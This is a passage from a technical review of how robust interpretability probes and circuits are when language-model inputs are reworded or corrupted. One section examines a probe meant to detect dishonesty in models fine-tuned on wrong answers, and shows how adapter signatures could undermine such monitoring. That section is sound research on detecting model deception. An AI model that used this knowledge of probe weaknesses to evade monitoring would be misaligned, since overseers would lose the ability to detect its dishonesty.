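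Haller and colleagues show that true and false statements generally become harder to separate when the text is altered. They conclude that models' knowledge is brittle and depends on superficial resemblance to the training data, but it is less certain that brittle knowledge causes this effect.

Heavy noise can destroy the information needed to judge a statement. A punctuation mark every five characters breaks up most words, and one wrong letter can turn "Iran" into "Iraq". People would also make mistakes on such text, so mild alterations are better evidence of brittleness than severe ones. The Yoda version is especially useful because it keeps the words intact, and AUROC still fell in line with the rise in perplexity.

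Negation can't explain the decline, although it reverses whether a statement is true. A new probe can learn the reversed labels as easily as the original ones, and negation left the AUROC of both activation probes unchanged. It did lower the AUROC of P(True), which has no training step and so can't adapt.

Perplexity is a weaker explanation than the fitted lines suggest. Translation lowered AUROC sharply without measurably raising perplexity, so unfamiliarity, as measured here, can't explain that loss. For typos and punctuation, adding more noise both raises perplexity and removes information. A line fitted to all the alterations mixes these effects. Haller and colleagues got a similar decline when they replaced perplexity with counts of word sequences in the training data, but that measure has the same problem.

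The information may also have moved to a different layer or token. Haller and colleagues chose the best layer using the original statements and kept it for every altered version, so a probe at another layer might have done better. They also read only the last token, so they may have missed information held at other tokens.

The largest Llama model provides some evidence that the probes missed information the model still had. Its non-linear probe had a slope of −1.53 on True-False and −5.30 on MMLU, while P(True), the model's own judgement, had slopes of only −0.37 and −0.92. If the model could no longer use the knowledge, its own judgements should have declined about as fast as the probe's, unless they were much less accurate to begin with.

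The study also includes no ordinary paraphrases, so it is better evidence about damaged or unusual text than about reworded questions.

### A truth probe that survived rewording

An experiment with milder changes gave a more reassuring result. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, trained a probe on correct and incorrect answers to TruthfulQA questions, using vectors from layer 20 of Qwen2-7B. The probe scored 0.926 on reworded answers to questions it had not seen.

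Cho and colleagues describe this as a 7.2% decline, but they measure it from a score of 0.998 on the training data. A fairer baseline is the original answers to unseen questions, on which their probe for the same model scored about 0.94. The difference is then 0.01 to 0.02, no larger than the uncertainty in the 0.94 figure, so rewording may have barely lowered the score.

The rewordings were very mild, however. They only added phrases such as "To be precise" or "Simply put" before the answer, and the probe read the last token, which was usually the same as before. This result doesn't contradict the decline that Haller and colleagues found, because the two studies made very different changes.

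A probe that still works when the introductory phrase changes may not work on new kinds of questions. When Cho and colleagues trained probes on one dataset and tested them on others, AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66. Training on several datasets together raised it to between 0.73 and 0.91 in instruction-tuned models with at least 1 billion parameters. Training a probe on more varied material can therefore produce a more general direction, much as it did in Devbunova's experiment.

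### The dishonesty direction and its missing control

The largest reported drop comes from *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*. The study fine-tuned two versions of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. Both versions used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights called an adapter. The study then trained a probe to tell the two versions apart by their activation vectors, averaged over all tokens.

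The probe's AUROC was at least 0.9997 on questions in their original wording but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases of 106 held-out TruthfulQA questions. The paper concludes that the direction depended on the wording.

But the paper gives no score from the paraphrase experiment for those 106 questions in their original wording. The probe did very well on unseen questions in the main experiment, which used cross-validation. However, according to the paper, the adapters in the paraphrase experiment may have had different settings from those in the main one, because the original computing environment was lost. The high and low scores may come from different fine-tuned models, so the drop can't be attributed to wording alone.

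Two other results make wording an unlikely explanation for the whole drop. The same kind of probe scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on MMLU questions, which differ from TruthfulQA questions in both wording and subject. And within each model, scores differed by no more than 0.02 between the three kinds of paraphrase, which were replacing individual words, restructuring the sentence, and translating it into another language and back. If wording were the cause, we would expect the lightest changes to lower the scores less.

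A change of adapters could produce this pattern. In the study's control experiment, a probe could tell apart two more versions of each model, even though both were fine-tuned on random data unrelated to honesty, with an AUROC of about 0.99 to 1.00. Each adapter evidently leaves its own signature. If the dishonesty probe had partly learned the signatures of the original adapters, it could fail with new ones however the questions were worded. The direction that separated the control adapters overlapped little with the dishonesty direction, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because other adapters may leave signatures in other directions.

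Running the original wording of the 106 questions through the same adapters would help show whether the paraphrases caused the drop. If the probe scored near 1, wording would be the likely cause, whereas a score near 0.55 would mean the paraphrases contributed little. The study also didn't train a new probe on the paraphrases, so it can't show whether the representations still contained the information.

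### A mechanism that carried over to new words

Researchers can test whether the same part of the network still does the same job, rather than whether a probe still works. Munigety (2026) did this in *From Correlation to Cause* with GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the school, Tom gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary".

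Munigety ran the model on pairs of sentences that differed only in their names. Activation patching then copied the output of one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, from the first run into the second. The effect is the share of the difference between the two runs that the copied output restores:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{second}}}{\Delta_{\text{first}}-\Delta_{\text{second}}}$$

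Here $\Delta$ is the score of the first sentence's correct name minus the score of its other name. A recovery of 0 means the head's output made no difference, and 1 means it restored the whole gap. The table shows the effects of the strongest head, head 9 in layer 9, and of two others.

| Sentences | Layer 9, head 9 | Layer 9, head 6 | Layer 10, head 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.02 | 0.32 | −0.54 |
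| New places and objects | 1.07 | 0.33 | −0.58 |
| New sentence frame | 0.96 | 0.30 | −0.54 |

The new frame was "After Mary and Tom arrived at the school, it was Tom who handed a book to". All three heads kept nearly the same effect, including the one that works against the correct answer. This is better evidence of a general mechanism than a short distance would be, because it measures what the heads contribute to the answer. The strongest head's recovery rose slightly, from 1.02 to 1.07, but recovery is a share of a gap that also changes with the wording, so the rise doesn't mean that the head became more useful.

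The task is simple and the model is old, but there is related evidence from larger models. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) traced circuits, meaning the components and connections that contribute most to a result, in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B as they rated texts. For one task in Qwen, the connections in the circuits for the original and reworded instructions overlapped by 74.9%. Circuits traced from two halves of the same data overlapped by 65–70%, and random ones by less than 5%. Rewording therefore changed the circuit no more than using different examples did. However, the overlap doesn't show that each shared connection has the same effect under both wordings.

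Munigety's study also found features that carried over to the new wording less well than the heads did. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks a vector down into a larger set of features, only some of which are active at once, produced features that responded when a particular name was the correct answer. The ten most selective features still responded strongly in the new sentence frame, with average activations of 27 to 44, compared with 28 to 52 in the original. But removing one of them lowered the correct name's lead by 0.42 on average, down from 0.89.

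A detector based on these features would have missed the change, because its AUROC stayed at 1.00 in the new frame. This was an easy test, though, since the negative examples didn't contain the name. The exact size of the loss is uncertain because another part of the paper gives the average effect in the original frame as 0.67. For the name "Sid", the two estimates of the effect in the original frame are 0.34 and 0.85, compared with 0.08 in the new frame.

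The heads and the features also differed on new names. GPT-2 small still completed every sentence correctly with eight names that the autoencoder hadn't seen in training, but none of the ten features responded most strongly to any of them. Three other features did, one of them to Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate. Munigety had ranked the features by how well they picked out the original names, and this ranking missed features that worked for several new names.
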